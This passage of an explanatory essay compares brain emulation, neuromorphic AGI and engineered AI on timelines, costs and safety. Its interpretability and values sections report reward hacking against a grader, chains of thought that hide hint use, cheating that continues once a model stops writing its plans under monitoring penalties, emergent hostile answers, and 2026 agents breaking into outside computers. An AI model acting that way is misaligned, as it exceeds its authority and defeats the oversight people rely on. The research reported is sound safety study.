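| 2057 | 2060 | 2070 | Engineered | Neuromorphic, in 2055 |

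Probes prevent neuromorphic AGI from arriving first in the second row and cause it to arrive first in the third. Eth thinks futures like the one in the second row are more likely. Neuromorphic AGI and emulation both depend on neuroscience, so they may well arrive close together, and a shift of a few years in either could change which comes first. Engineered AI depends on different research, so it is more likely to arrive long before both or long after.

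The logic is sound, but the two brain-based routes may not be so close in time. Neuromorphic AGI could arrive decades before emulation if it needs only partial knowledge, as Bostrom expects, and a ten-year boost would not let emulation catch up. Recent forecasts also suggest that engineered AI will arrive well before both, as in the first row, in which case probes would not change which route comes first. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading guide to Bostrom's book, similarly says that promoting emulation looks better if emulation and AI are likely to arrive at about the same time.

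Eth's argument applies to any tool that helps emulation much more than it helps neuromorphic AGI. Better scanning is at least as good an example of such a tool as probes are. Eth and Byrnes therefore give separate reasons to prefer work on brain maps to work on the brain's learning algorithm.

### How much can AI help with emulation?

AI has already greatly reduced the work of mapping brains. When researchers mapped a cubic millimetre of human cortex, expert reviewers spent more than 3.5 hours correcting each neuron. At that rate, correcting a whole human brain would take 300 billion hours. PATHFINDER software has reportedly cut proofreading work by a factor of 80, but even with that reduction, a whole brain would take nearly 4 billion hours, or almost 2 million people working for a year. Further improvements are likely, because tracing neurons in images is the kind of well-defined task that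 AI does best.

*Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a 2023 discussion, ranks the other parts of the job by how soon AI could speed them up. Modelling a brain's activity from its wiring comes next, then getting more information from each microscope image. Designing the microscopes and tissue-preparation machines would be harder for AI. Running the factories and repairing huge numbers of microscopes would be hardest, requiring something close to a superintelligence with a fleet of robots.

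AI could also help researchers work out why a model has failed. If a simulated piece of brain tissue behaves differently from real tissue, there may be a mistake in the software, the scan or the original experiment, and AI assistants could check all three at once. But the model may lack something nobody has thought to measure. One participant in the discussion worried that researchers would keep adjusting a bad model until it fitted their data and never discover what was missing.

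Schons's doubts about a large overall speed-up still apply, because these tasks are only part of the work. If tracing took four years of a ten-year project, software that did it instantly would still leave six years of work.

### Davidad's proposal

At a Foresight Institute workshop, David Dalrymple, a researcher better known as davidad, presented a plan to upload people before 2040, given unlimited funding. Supporters hoped that copies of AI safety researchers could run faster than the originals and work out how to control AGI in time.

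The plan starts from the fact that people can react in a fraction of a second. That is too fast for chemicals to travel far through the brain, so the essential work must happen in synapses and in the electrical activity of cell membranes. Davidad concluded that a scan could ignore much of the cell's interior but would have to measure dozens of kinds of protein in the membranes. Researchers could test this on organoids, small clumps of human brain tissue grown in a laboratory. They would record the activity of a living organoid, scan it after it died, and check whether a model built from the scan predicted the recording.

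Scanning a human brain this way in ten years would take about 600,000 microscopes and cost $120 billion. Powerful X-ray machines called synchrotrons might do it for about $3 billion, but they can't distinguish many proteins, so they would be enough only if researchers could predict the proteins from the shapes of the cells. To find out whether that's possible, the project would first have to measure both in samples from every part of the brain. Davidad estimated a 70% or so chance that the membrane proteins would be a serious obstacle.

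The most damaging objection was that speed matters less for hard intellectual work, which can take weeks and depends on lasting changes to synapses. One commenter imagined uploading a mathematics champion just before an exam, without the ability to form new memories. Another thought this copy might still do well in the exam but could never master a new subject. The example has become less favourable to emulation since 2023, because engineered AI can now solve much harder problems than those in school competitions. AI safety researchers would need to develop new ideas over months, which the uploads could not do.

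Davidad agreed that uploads made by any process he knew of would probably be unable to learn. He also doubted that uploads would be enough to save the world even if they could learn, and said this was partly why he had stopped working on the idea. The plan identified some useful experiments, but it was not a route to AGI by 2040 because it included no way for uploads to learn.

### If engineered AGI comes first

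If engineered AGI arrived tomorrow, emulation would still take at least six months and probably more than a year, according to the same LessWrong writer who estimated the effect of emulation research on AGI. The estimate assumes that superintelligent AI could do all the analysis and planning almost instantly. The remaining delays are physical:

| Step | Why it would still take time |
|---|---|
| Find the learning rules | Each batch of laboratory-grown neurons needs one to three months to mature |
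| Test the process on mice | Each round of testing might take two months, and there would probably be several |
| Scan a human brain | Preparing the tissue takes several weeks, and scanning takes a year with 16,000 microscopes or three months with 64,000 |
| Check the emulation | Some faults might appear only after months of simulated life |

Most of these steps have to happen in order. Nobody would want to destroy a person's brain in a scan and then discover that the scan had missed an important protein. The six-month figure assumes about $10 billion of equipment and success on the first attempt.

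The learning rules are the most uncertain part. A million measurements of how neurons change would cost about $100 million, and 100 million would cost $5–10 billion, but nobody knows how many are needed. AI might replace some of these experiments with simulations of individual molecules, though a simulated measurement currently costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as a real one. Better algorithms could close that gap. Experiments on real neurons would still have to wait for the neurons to grow, even if a very intelligent AI ran them.

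Checking the result could add months by itself. Even at five times human speed, simulating a year of life would take 73 days. If the emulation developed a fault near the end of that year, the researchers would have to correct the model and start again.

Brain emulation would probably take more than a year to follow an engineered AGI that only matches a well-educated adult. Such a machine could do a lot of research, but it would not immediately solve every problem in neuroscience or build tens of thousands of microscopes. The delay could be much longer if nobody wanted to pay for emulation once engineered AI could do the same work more cheaply.

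Starting emulation research now would not shorten this delay by much, because a capable AI could redo most of the work faster and better. The writer estimates that emulation research done before AGI arrives would save only about two weeks if AGI arrives in three years, and about three months if it takes 20 years.

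## Which kind of general intelligence would be safest?

Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that neuromorphic AGI would be the most dangerous of the three kinds. Eth agrees, and thinks emulation would probably be the safest. Both wrote before large language models, when it was reasonable to expect that engineers would write an artificial mind themselves and understand it. Trained networks have removed much of engineered AI's supposed safety advantage over neuromorphic AGI. A faithful copy of a decent person is still plausibly the most trustworthy kind of machine, but the first emulations might not be faithful.

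### Eth's J-curve

Bostrom objects to neuromorphic AGI because its builders could succeed without understanding what they had built. He compares them to a student who copies a classmate's exam answers and learns less than someone who worked them out. A designer might borrow a feature of the cortex because it improves performance, without knowing why it helps or what else it affects. Bostrom preferred a mathematical approach, partly because he hoped it would let people prove theorems about how a system would behave as it became more intelligent.

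The builders of an emulation would copy even more of the brain, and they might do so with even less understanding of how it works. But Eth explains the ranking by arguing that an emulation would also have compassion and other human values if the person scanned had them. A neuromorphic AGI would be as messy as a brain but would lack the protection of those values.

Eth draws the argument as a J-shaped curve, with likeness to the brain on the horizontal axis and expected safety on the vertical axis. The curve combines two effects. The first lowers safety as likeness increases, because more brain-like machines are messier, which makes it harder to align their goals and conduct with the values people choose for them. The second raises safety steeply at the far end, because a very close copy of a brain already has human values. This second effect is close to zero along most of the curve, because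 a machine with 70% of the brain's mechanisms might have none of a person's compassion.

Eth did not fit the curve to any data, and trained language models are hard to place on it. These ratings are rough judgements:

| Kind of machine | How easily could people align it to chosen values? | Which human values would it start with? |
|---|---|---|
| Software written by hand | Fairly easily, if programmers can state the values precisely | None |
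| Trained language model | Uncertain, because nobody fully understands its workings | Wide knowledge of human values, but an unreliable tendency to act on them |
| Neuromorphic AGI | Probably with difficulty | Depends on which of the brain's drives its designers copy |
| Faithful emulation | With difficulty | Those of the person scanned |

### How well can researchers read a trained network?

Bostrom's objection to neuromorphic AGI, that it could succeed without full understanding, also applies to today's engineered AI. He gave the same reason in 2014 for warning against "brute force" methods, such as genetic algorithms, which imitate evolution and use enormous computing power in place of insight. Companies train language models differently, but they can't fully explain the results either.

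Researchers have made some progress in explaining how these models work. In March 2025, a team at Anthropic traced how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku produced some of its answers. They built a more readable stand-in for parts of the network, whose units often matched recognisable concepts, and traced how those units influenced one another. They found that when the model wrote a rhyming couplet, it often selected a rhyme before starting the second line. In one case, when the researchers suppressed the concept "rabbit", the model ended the line with "habit" instead. This is good evidence that the concept had helped cause the original ending. But the method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured only part of what the model was doing.

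Another Anthropic experiment that month tested whether people could find a bad goal hidden in a model. Researchers secretly trained a model to exploit errors in the system that graded its answers, then asked four teams to discover what was wrong. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. Inspection can therefore find some hidden goals, although the teams knew there was something to find, and the model was much less capable than those of late 2026.

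Developers can also read the reasoning that many recent models write out before they answer. A monitor, usually another AI, can search this reasoning for signs of cheating or deception. This works only if the written reasoning reflects what produced the answer. In 2025, Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where a model used the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

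Training can make this worse. When OpenAI researchers penalised a model for writing about its plans to cheat, it sometimes kept cheating but stopped writing about its plans. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its model's reasoning had become harder to monitor. This seriously weakens any claim that engineered AI is the transparent option, because written reasoning is one of the few things about a model that people can read without special tools. Different training might reverse the decline, but developers cannot assume that a more capable model will be easier to check.

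Trained networks still have the large advantage of being easier to study than living brains. Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) point out in *NeuroAI for AI Safety* that AI researchers can see every weight and every unit's activity, and can change part of a network to test what it does. Neuroscientists can do this only in very limited ways. However, an emulation or a neuromorphic AGI would also be a computer system, so its builders could normally record and edit its parts too.

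It is unclear whether an artificial network or a brain model would be easier to understand, even with full access to both. Artificial networks seem to pack many concepts into the same units, which makes the concepts hard to separate. Brains have more distinct regions, and neurons that respond to similar things are often close together. But a human brain has at least 100 times as many connections as the largest language models that Mineault and colleagues considered. Nobody has had complete access to a working human brain model, so a fair comparison has not yet been possible.

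### Can a machine learn values from writing?

Eth thought that programmers would face a "Herculean" task in explaining fairness or happiness to an engineered AGI. Language models have made this look much less daunting. They learn from millions of human arguments, stories and apologies, without anyone having to write a definition of fairness for them, and they can usually explain why it would be unfair to give one child three biscuits and another none.

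Eth mentioned proposals for AI to learn values from people's behavior and feedback, but his curve includes human values only as something a very brain-like machine would have built in. A language model shares very little of the brain's structure but has learned a great deal about what people value. However, a system can know these values without acting on them, just as a fraudster can understand honesty. The harder problem is making it act on them, including when it could achieve more by ignoring them.

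In early 2025, researchers showed how unreliable GPT-4o's good conduct could be. They trained it to write code with hidden security flaws, then asked it about unrelated subjects. On a selected set of questions, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including saying that AIs should enslave humans. The original model did not do this. A human programmer who took a job writing insecure code would probably not come to support enslaving humanity. Training on human writing had evidently given the model several ways to behave, and a small amount of further training could change which one it used.

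In 2026, AI agents from more than one leading company exceeded their authority, in some cases by breaking into outside organisations' computers. Training a system on nearly everything people have written about trespassing therefore does not ensure that it will stay within its authority.

The left-hand end of Eth's curve therefore needs two corrections. Engineered AI is messier than he expected, which makes it less safe, but it also learns about human values, which makes it safer. We don't know which correction is larger. Bostrom's ranking of engineered AI as safer than neuromorphic AGI was convincing when the choice was between software that people understood and software that they didn't, but much less so now that both would probably be trained networks.

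### Copying the brain's social drives

Byrnes thinks the safety of a brain-like AGI would depend on whether its designers could reproduce the drives that make people care about each other. In Mineault and colleagues' summary, his theory divides the brain into two subsystems. The learning subsystem includes the neocortex and makes up about 96% of the brain. It starts with almost no knowledge and builds a model of the world during life. The steering subsystem is mostly in the hypothalamus and brainstem, and genes specify most of it. It sends the rewards and other signals that set the learning subsystem's goals.

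For example, a newborn has no concept of friendship. But if the steering subsystem makes company feel good and isolation feel bad, the learning subsystem will gradually learn who the child's friends are and how to keep them. If engineers connected the same learning algorithm to a reward for making money, it might learn as much about friendship but treat it only as a way to make money.

Byrnes therefore wants researchers to find the circuits behind human social and moral instincts, edit them, and put something similar into an AGI. If he is right, Eth's single scale is too simple, because overall likeness to the brain is a poor guide to safety. A machine could copy the 96% and have no concern for people, while one that copied only the relevant parts of the other 4% could care a great deal about people.

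Finding the right drives would be hard, partly because different motives can produce the same behaviour. Suppose a man finds a wallet and returns it. He might sympathise with the owner, want a good reputation or fear getting caught. Researchers who only watched him return wallets couldn't tell which motive to copy. Yet a machine driven by reputation or fear of getting caught might keep the wallet when it was sure nobody would know. Recording the man's brain could help, but only if the researchers knew which signals to look for.

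Mineault and colleagues list several more obstacles. Human rewards vary with the situation and the body's needs. Food, for example, is less rewarding after a large meal. Inverse reinforcement learning, a method for inferring an agent's goals from its choices, works only on small problems and relies on assumptions that people probably violate. Little data exists on how inborn rewards develop into more complex goals. Recent surveys of brain cells found that most of the genetic variety is below the cortex, where Byrnes places the steering subsystem. This fits his view that genes specify those regions in detail, but it also suggests that 4% of the brain could contain a lot of complexity.

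Editing the drives might be as hard as finding them. Most people would want an AGI to have compassion but no desire for revenge. These drives may not be separate, though. A machine without anger might also be less willing to object when someone treats another person unfairly.

Companies would also have a strong reason to use the learning algorithm before anyone understood the drives, because it could make a product more capable immediately, while compassion might be hard to sell. This is the best remaining argument for Bostrom's ranking. Neuromorphic AGI need not be dangerous, but researchers could discover the learning algorithm that makes it powerful long before they understand the drives that would make it kind.

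### The hopeful case for brain-inspired safety

Mineault and colleagues are more hopeful. They agree that copying a brain indiscriminately would also copy human prejudice and aggression, so they propose to study the brain's useful safety features and transfer only those. Engineers could add these features to conventional AI without building a neuromorphic AGI.

An artificial network can mistake one object for another when a picture is changed too slightly for a person to notice. Under one proposal, researchers could train a model to predict how an animal's visual neurons respond to images, study why that model is harder to fool, and build the same protection into other AI systems. Another proposal would use recordings of people's brains to train AI on how they reach a decision as well as on the decision itself. This might help AI learn skills that people find hard to explain, such as avoiding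 a car accident or noticing that someone is upset.

These ideas could make AI more reliable, but a reliable AI can still have bad goals. A robot that always recognises pedestrians is safer only if it also avoids hitting them. The proposals that deal with goals, such as discovering the brain's reward functions, are among the least developed. Mineault and colleagues acknowledge that many of their proposals are at a very early stage.

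Another problem is that brain recording is improving much more slowly than AI computing power. According to the roadmap's shorter online summary, also called *NeuroAI for AI safety*, the capacity of electrode recordings doubles every 5.2 years and that of imaging every 1.6 years, while the computing power used for AI doubles every 6 to 10 months. Over five years, those rates would multiply electrode capacity by about 2, imaging capacity by about 9, and AI computing power by about 64 to 1,000. Neuroscience would have to speed up greatly, or find something useful with modest data, to affect the first AGI. Better tools for interpreting AI could arrive sooner, because researchers can apply many of neuroscience's existing methods to artificial networks without collecting new brain data.

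### Why trust an emulation?

The case for trusting emulations is that an accurate copy has the motives of a person whom other people already know. Its builders could choose someone who has shown good character for decades, including toward people who could do nothing for her, whereas no engineered AI has such a record.

Eth adds that psychologists and psychiatrists already have ways to detect antisocial tendencies in people, and could use the same methods on emulations. He also thinks that small mistakes might do little harm, because brains tolerate small disturbances. Researchers would probably have practised on worms, flies and mice first, so a human emulation should not be a complete surprise to them.

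Psychological screening would help, but copying makes a mistake more harmful. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1 in 50 candidates would abuse the power an emulation might have, and that a test rejects 80% of them along with 10% of everyone else. About 1 in 220 of those who pass would still be untrustworthy. That is a good result for hiring one person, but if a company made 1,000 copies of one successful candidate, there would be about a 1-in-220 chance that all 1,000 were untrustworthy, and they might cooperate with each other unusually well. Real tests may be much worse at predicting how someone would behave with far more power than she has ever had.

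The choice of whom to copy might also have little to do with ethics. Eth expects the public would want unusually ethical people to be copied first, at least while the technology was new. But he accepts that in an economy like the one Hanson describes, companies would copy the most profitable workers. Eth says Hanson claims to have at least weak evidence that most of these workers would be more law-abiding and trustworthy than most people today.

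### When the copy is slightly wrong

Eth's claim that brains tolerate small mistakes is only partly right. Many people can still think and speak after losing a large amount of brain tissue. But small chemical changes throughout the brain can have large effects on mood, memory and judgement. Alcohol can impair judgement, antidepressants change how people process emotions, sedatives such as Valium can stop them forming memories, and losing sleep makes it harder to retain what they have learned.

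Errors in an emulation's plasticity rules would affect synapses everywhere, so they could act more like a drug than an injury. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* warns that an upload could turn out to be effectively drunk or insane. A slow drift might be more dangerous, because the emulation could pass every psychological test before becoming more suspicious or less sympathetic.

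Companies might also sell the crude early emulations that Bostrom expected. *Superintelligence 27* summarises his book's concern that preserving someone's values might require a more accurate emulation than making her economically useful would. An emulated accountant could be worth selling as soon as she did the accounts correctly. Her owners would then have less reason to spend another billion dollars checking that she still valued honesty.

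The career-advice charity 80,000 Hours points out that even an accurate copy of a human mind might not keep its human motives in such a strange digital environment. A newly emulated woman might have no physical contact with her family, and her owners could pause her whenever they liked. If she ran at five times human speed, waiting half an hour for a friend's reply would feel like two and a half hours. Some people would probably cope with this much better than others, but nobody could test that properly before the first emulation existed.

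She might also gain a great deal of power. Most people can do only limited harm because they depend on others, who can refuse to help them. Someone who could make thousands of loyal copies of herself would depend on others much less. Human values alone are a weak guarantee of safety, since every dictator has had a human brain. Making her much more intelligent would add another risk, because it would change her brain far more than taking a drug would.

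### Theft and computer security

Copying also makes theft dangerous. Someone who stole the files of an emulated scientist could make her work without pay and restart her from a saved copy whenever she refused to cooperate. Sandberg worries, Gizmodo reports, that people might copy digital minds illegally, edit them or erase them instantly. At first, thieves would need thousands of expensive processors to run a stolen mind, which would rule out most criminals but not governments.

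Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, conclude that much of the risk depends on whether defenders or attackers have the advantage in computer security. Emulation looks comparatively safe if owners can reliably control who uses their processors. But if processing time is easy to steal, emulations could destabilise relations between countries, because whoever took over the most computers could run the most digital workers or soldiers.

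Whether emulation research should be open also depends on whether computers can be made secure. If they can, Eckersley and Sandberg think that publishing the methods and software would make emulation safer, because more people could look for mistakes and no single group would have a secret lead. If they can't, openness might instead help whoever is best at stealing computers to run emulations on.

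They tentatively favoured openness because they saw some reasons to think computers could be made secure. That judgement needs revisiting now that AI can find and exploit security flaws. This doesn't necessarily favour attackers, since defenders can use the same AI to find the flaws first, but it makes their judgement less certain than it was in 2014. A laboratory could also limit openness to its software, publishing its neuron models while keeping every volunteer's brain scan data offline.

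Eckersley and Sandberg also suggest, with less confidence, that scanning brains before neuroscientists fully understand them may be safer, because more emulations would then exist at the start. This supports the argument for scanning before studying the brain's learning algorithm. But it conflicts with the need for accurate plasticity rules, since a laboratory that scanned brains before understanding them would be more likely to produce a distorted mind.

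### Could an emulation suffer?

An emulation that was safe for everyone else might still suffer. Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, proposes that researchers judge the treatment of a virtual animal by analogy with a real one. As BioEdge explains his view, nobody knows how to prove that an emulation feels nothing, so researchers should treat it as if it may have the same mental properties as the original. An emulated mouse would then deserve painkillers or a virtual equivalent. The problem is worse for emulated people, since failed early versions might be confused or frightened and unable to tell anyone. Some safety measures would also be cruel, such as deceiving an emulated person to test her honesty, or deleting her when she failed. *Sims and Vulnerability* argues that protecting emulations is mainly a task for institutions, and that several competing ones would be better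 than a single central authority, which might itself abuse the emulations. But competition could also encourage companies to move their emulations to wherever the rules were weakest, so the institutions would need some common minimum standards.

### Emulated people or tested machines?

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* argues that even a perfect emulation would probably not be more trustworthy than an AI system. Developers will have put far more effort into designing and testing their AI, and they can see much more of what happens inside a language model than inside a person. If they want to know what people value, they can ask living people, which is cheaper and doesn't require a fatal brain scan.

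The last point is strong, because researchers can already learn a great deal about human values from language models and interviews, and an emulation would add little as a source of that information. The argument about visibility is weaker, because an emulation's builders could also record everything inside it. OpenAI's report of declining monitorability weakens it further.

The argument about testing depends on how good the tests are. Developers can run an AI through millions of situations, which nobody could do with a living person. But passing a test is weak evidence if the system can tell it is being tested. An emulation might be able to tell too, though it would start with motives that people share and have some experience of judging.

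If a brain emulation and an engineered AI both existed and worked as intended, a faithful emulation of a carefully chosen person would probably be safer to trust with a small amount of power. This advantage becomes less certain as the power increases, because people have little experience with anyone who can copy herself. But an inaccurate emulation might be harder to trust than either a living person or an engineered AI, because she could seem entirely human even though her motives had changed.

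## Does it matter which comes first if the others follow?

Building brain emulations first could be a mistake even if they are the safer kind of AGI. Emulated people could do AI research, so a world with emulations would probably go on to build engineered AGI and face its dangers then. Bostrom calls this shift from emulation to engineered AGI the second transition. The case for building emulations first therefore depends on whether emulated people would handle engineered AGI better than biological people would.

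### Two transitions or one

Bostrom considers engineered AI ultimately more powerful than emulations. If emulations come first, humanity has to survive their arrival and then the arrival of engineered AI. If engineered AI comes first and shares human values, it could deal with any trouble caused by emulations built later, so only the first transition would be very dangerous.

*Superintelligence 27* lists Bostrom's reasons why emulations might also make the second transition easier. A new AI would have less of an advantage over minds that were already numerous and fast, and a smaller gap in ability probably makes a machine easier to control. The group that led in emulation could also use its fast workers to extend its lead, and then develop AI without rivals close behind. Bostrom thought that emulation probably reduces the risk from the first transition, but he was unsure about the total risk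 from both.

Eth prefers emulation first, even though he expects the second transition to be the more dangerous one. He thinks emulations of intelligent, ethical people would design engineered AI better than we would. They could think faster and so give an AI far more feedback about human values in a given time. Eth also mentions a proposal to connect an AGI to a human brain, which would supply the wishes for the AGI to carry out. A virtual brain would be much easier to connect than a living one, and a fast emulation would be better able to keep up with the AGI. He argues that if a team of these emulations couldn't make engineered AI safe, ordinary researchers would have even less chance.

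Fast emulations could be especially valuable to whoever was ahead in a race. In the talk *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, based on joint work with Carl Shulman, Salamon uses the example of the atomic bomb, which the United States built four years before anyone else. If the leader in a future race had emulations that ran at 1,000 times human speed, a four-year lead would give the emulations 4,000 subjective years to design safety measures. At five times human speed, which may be the limit on current chips, they would have 20.

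Twenty years would still be very useful, but emulations working to make AI more powerful would think just as fast as those working to make it safe. Speed therefore helps only if emulations spend a larger share of their effort on safety than people do, or if the leader uses the extra time to be careful. Eth accepts that competition could prevent this. In the emulation economy Hanson describes, companies compete much harder than they do today and might see safeguards as a luxury.

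### When an extra transition is worth the risk

A simple formula shows how much better the emulations would have to be. Let *a* be the chance of catastrophe if engineered AI comes first, and *e* the chance that the arrival of emulations causes one. Let *b* be the chance that engineered AI causes a catastrophe if it arrives after emulations. Humanity gets through both transitions with probability (1 − e)(1 − b), so the total risk with emulation first is e + (1 − e)b. This is less than *a* only if

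b < (a − e)/(1 − e)

If *a* is 20% and *e* is 5%, *b* must be below 0.15/0.95, or about 15.8%, so emulations would have to cut the risk from engineered AI by about a fifth. If they were no better at handling it than we are, putting emulations first would raise the total risk from 20% to 24%. The table gives the result for other invented values.

| Risk if engineered AI comes first (*a*) | Risk from emulations (*e*) | Later risk from engineered AI (*b*) must be below | Required reduction in engineered AI's risk |
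|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 47.4% | 5% |
| 20% | 5% | 15.8% | 21% |
| 10% | 5% | 5.3% | 47% |
| 20% | 15% | 5.9% | 71% |

People who think engineered AI is very dangerous therefore have the most reason to want emulation first. Bostrom similarly thought that promoting emulation looks better to someone who doubts that people can solve the problem of controlling AI.

The formula assumes that a push for emulation produces emulation, but it might produce neuromorphic AGI instead. Let *q* be the chance of that and *n* the risk that neuromorphic AGI would bring. The total risk becomes

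qn + (1 − q)[e + (1 − e)b]

If *a* stays at 20% and *e* at 5%, and emulations would halve the later risk from engineered AI, then *b* is 10%. A push that was certain to produce emulation would then reduce the total risk to 14.5%, a gain of 5.5 percentage points. If neuromorphic AGI has a 30% risk, a 20% chance (*q*) of the push producing it by accident reduces the gain to 2.4 points, and a chance of about 35% eliminates it. If emulations made engineered AI only a little safer, with *b* at 15%, a 7% chance would be enough to eliminate the gain. Bostrom expected neuromorphic AI to arrive before emulation, which implies that *q* is well above either of these break-even chances.

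The result also depends on neuromorphic AGI being more dangerous than engineered AI, which is less clear now than when Bostrom wrote. If both had a 20% risk, ending up with neuromorphic AGI would waste the effort but not make anything worse, and a 35% chance of that outcome would leave 3.6 of the 5.5 points.

### Which obstacle falls last?

The danger of a transition also depends on its speed, because a sudden one gives people less time to notice mistakes and respond. Shulman and Sandberg's *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010) examines an old argument that cheap computers as powerful as a brain would soon lead to human-level AI. Sandberg's *Why early singularities are softer* (2010) explains their conclusion about speed.

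If AI software is easy to write, the first human-level AI will arrive as soon as someone can afford a computer big enough to run it. Little computing power will be left over to run more copies, so growth will depend on building more hardware. If the software is hard to write, computers will keep improving while researchers look for the missing ideas. Once researchers find those ideas, they will be able to run many copies at once, or a few very fast ones. This surplus of computing power is called a hardware overhang. An early arrival should therefore be fairly gradual and a late one abrupt, and Sandberg thought it was hard to argue coherently for an arrival that was both late and smooth.

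Sandberg pointed out that emulation could have a hardware overhang too. His later forecasting model, described in the section on forecasts, recorded whether computing, neuroscience or scanning was the last requirement to be met in each run:

| Last to arrive | Share of runs | Likely warning | Emulations that $1 million could run at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | 56% | Long, because emulations of small animals would come first | One at most |
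| Neuroscience | 35% | Perhaps very little, after years of apparent failure | Often up to 1,000, but sometimes billions |
| Scanning | 8% | Not discussed, but a few scanned people might supply most of the copies | Often up to 1,000, but sometimes billions |

Sandberg warned that these shares depend heavily on the model. When he used different data on computing costs, computing came last in only 32% of runs and neuroscience in 51%. The evidence from 2026 also suggests computing won't come last. AI companies already have enough chips to run an emulation, while scanning and neuroscience are far from ready.

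Eckersley and Sandberg thought emulation would be safer if it came sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. The boom in AI chips has made a gradual transition harder. The LessWrong writer who estimated the cost of running an emulation expects the world to have the equivalent of 100 million H100 chips by the end of 2027. At 20,000 chips per emulation, that is enough to run 5,000 if the chips did nothing else. Five thousand extra workers wouldn't transform the world economy. But if the number of chips doubled every two years for another 20 years, there would be enough for about 5 million emulations in 2047, close to Schons's optimistic date for the first one.

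### Three kinds of takeoff

The speed of a takeoff also depends on how quickly each kind of mind can be improved. Emulations would probably be slower to improve than engineered AI, because a brain's design is messy and limits what engineers can change. Bostrom was not convinced that this would make the takeoff slower overall, but he gave two reasons why it might. Emulations use computing power inefficiently, and they might surpass people only in speed and numbers, whereas an AI could combine all the available computing power in one far more intelligent mind.

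Engineered AI could improve very quickly without new chips. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes how recursive self-improvement could happen through better training methods and designs alone. Developers can use software improvements on existing computers immediately, without waiting years for new chip factories.

The main counterargument is that AI researchers need computing power for their experiments. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines it with a formula from economics in which research depends on both labour and computing, and neither can fully replace the other. If the two have equal weight, the speed of research relative to today is

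(½L^ρ + ½C^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where *L* and *C* are the amounts of labour and computing as multiples of today's, and ρ measures how easily one can replace the other. With ρ at −0.2 and computing fixed, even unlimited AI labour can't raise the speed above 2^5, or about 30 times today's. That is a real limit, but a slow takeoff it is not. At 30 times today's speed, ten years of progress would take four months.

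If one of today's leading engineered models were an AGI, it would start with a considerable hardware overhang, because running a model takes far less hardware than training it. The LessWrong writer assumes that one copy of a leading model needs 8 to 16 H100s, so 20,000 of those chips could run between 1,250 and 2,500 copies as soon as training ended. Shulman and Sandberg's reasoning therefore doesn't imply a gradual takeoff from today's engineered AI, even though companies train their best models on nearly as much hardware as they can afford.

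The takeoff from neuromorphic AGI has had much less attention, but it could be the sharpest of the three. The last thing missing would probably be an idea, such as how the cortex learns, and there would already be plenty of chips to run it on. If Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computing power is right, about 15 H100s could run a machine as efficient as the brain, so 100 million H100s could run more than 6 million such machines. The machine would have to be educated first, but if it ran at 100 times human speed, it could get twenty years of experience in 73 days, and engineers could then copy the result.

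A neuromorphic takeoff might also be gradual. Companies could discover the brain's methods one at a time and add each to their existing models, and each discovery might make little difference on its own. A sudden takeoff is more likely if the methods are useful only in combination.

### Hanson's emulation economy

Hanson has worked out in the most detail what might happen if emulation came first and nothing else followed for a while. In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), he assumed that designing an intelligent machine from scratch would be extremely hard and asked what copying uploads would do to wages.

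His example is an emulated contract lawyer. Someone offers to lend a new copy of her the money for a computer to run on, and she agrees if she thinks the copy could repay the loan and still have a life worth living. Even if most emulated lawyers refused, the few who agreed would keep making copies until wages for contract lawyers fell close to the lowest income that any of them would accept. Many human lawyers would lose their jobs, and a large fraction of all contract lawyers could be copies of the same woman.

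In his later work Hanson extends this to the whole economy. He told MIT IDE, a research programme on the digital economy, that most emulations would be copies of the best few hundred people and would typically run at 1,000 times human speed. Many would exist only for the few hours needed to finish a task. Their wages would barely cover the cost of running them. Biological people would all have to retire, though collectively they would be rich, presumably because they would own much of the growing economy. Anyone with only their labour to sell could be in serious trouble.

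*The Age of Em* uses a rough comparison with earlier eras to suggest that this economy would double in size in less than a month and that the era would last only a year or two. If the economy doubled every month, it would be 4,096 times as large after a year. An emulation running at the speed Hanson considers typical would experience that year as a thousand years.

Eth points out that this assumes emulations will become cheaper than human workers in most jobs, and the economy will adjust to them, before anyone builds another kind of AGI. The emulations themselves would presumably be trying to build one.

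Hanson defends his view by arguing that the gap should be measured in economic growth, not years. At the rate of progress he had estimated, engineered AI might be three centuries away, during which today's economy would double about 20 times. If emulations arrived halfway through, ten doublings would remain before engineered AI arrived. Those would take only ten months if the economy doubled every month, but ten doublings is enough for an era with its own way of life.

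This is consistent, but it assumes engineered AI is still far from finished when emulations arrive. If engineered AI were only one doubling away, the era would last a month. If engineered AGI arrived first, as now looks more likely, companies would have little reason to hire emulations. Falling computing costs wouldn't change that. An hour of emulated thought that costs $8,000 today would cost about $8 after 20 years if the price halved every two years, but the same chips would make engineered AI cheaper too.

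### Why the order may hardly matter

The LessWrong writer doubts that the choice between these orders will come up in practice. Emulation will probably arrive after engineered AGI, and the first emulations would be too expensive and slow to influence what happened next. One percent of the AI chips expected in 2027 could run 50 emulations. Even at five times human speed, they would do no more work than 250 people, who would be far cheaper to hire.

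The limit of about five times human speed comes from the need to keep thousands of chips in step. The chips must update the model brain every tenth of a millisecond of its own time. At five times human speed, they have 20 microseconds for each update. Calculating what the neurons do takes about 11, which leaves 9 for sending signals between chips. At ten times human speed, they would have only 10 microseconds, too few for the calculation alone. Better chips and networks should raise the limit, but Salamon's 4,000 years of extra thinking time would need a machine 200 times faster than this one.

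Engineers might get around the problem by training an artificial network to copy an emulation's behaviour using less computation, much as they train small language models to imitate large ones. The writer thinks this might work for a few seconds of behaviour but is much less confident that it would capture how a person's beliefs change over months. The reason for trusting the emulation would also apply less strongly to the copy, since the copy would be another trained network.

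The case is convincing for emulations as a workforce. It would be weaker if emulation arrived before engineered AGI after all, because a few trustworthy people with a long lead could still matter. The writer's main exception is a worldwide halt to developing more powerful AI.

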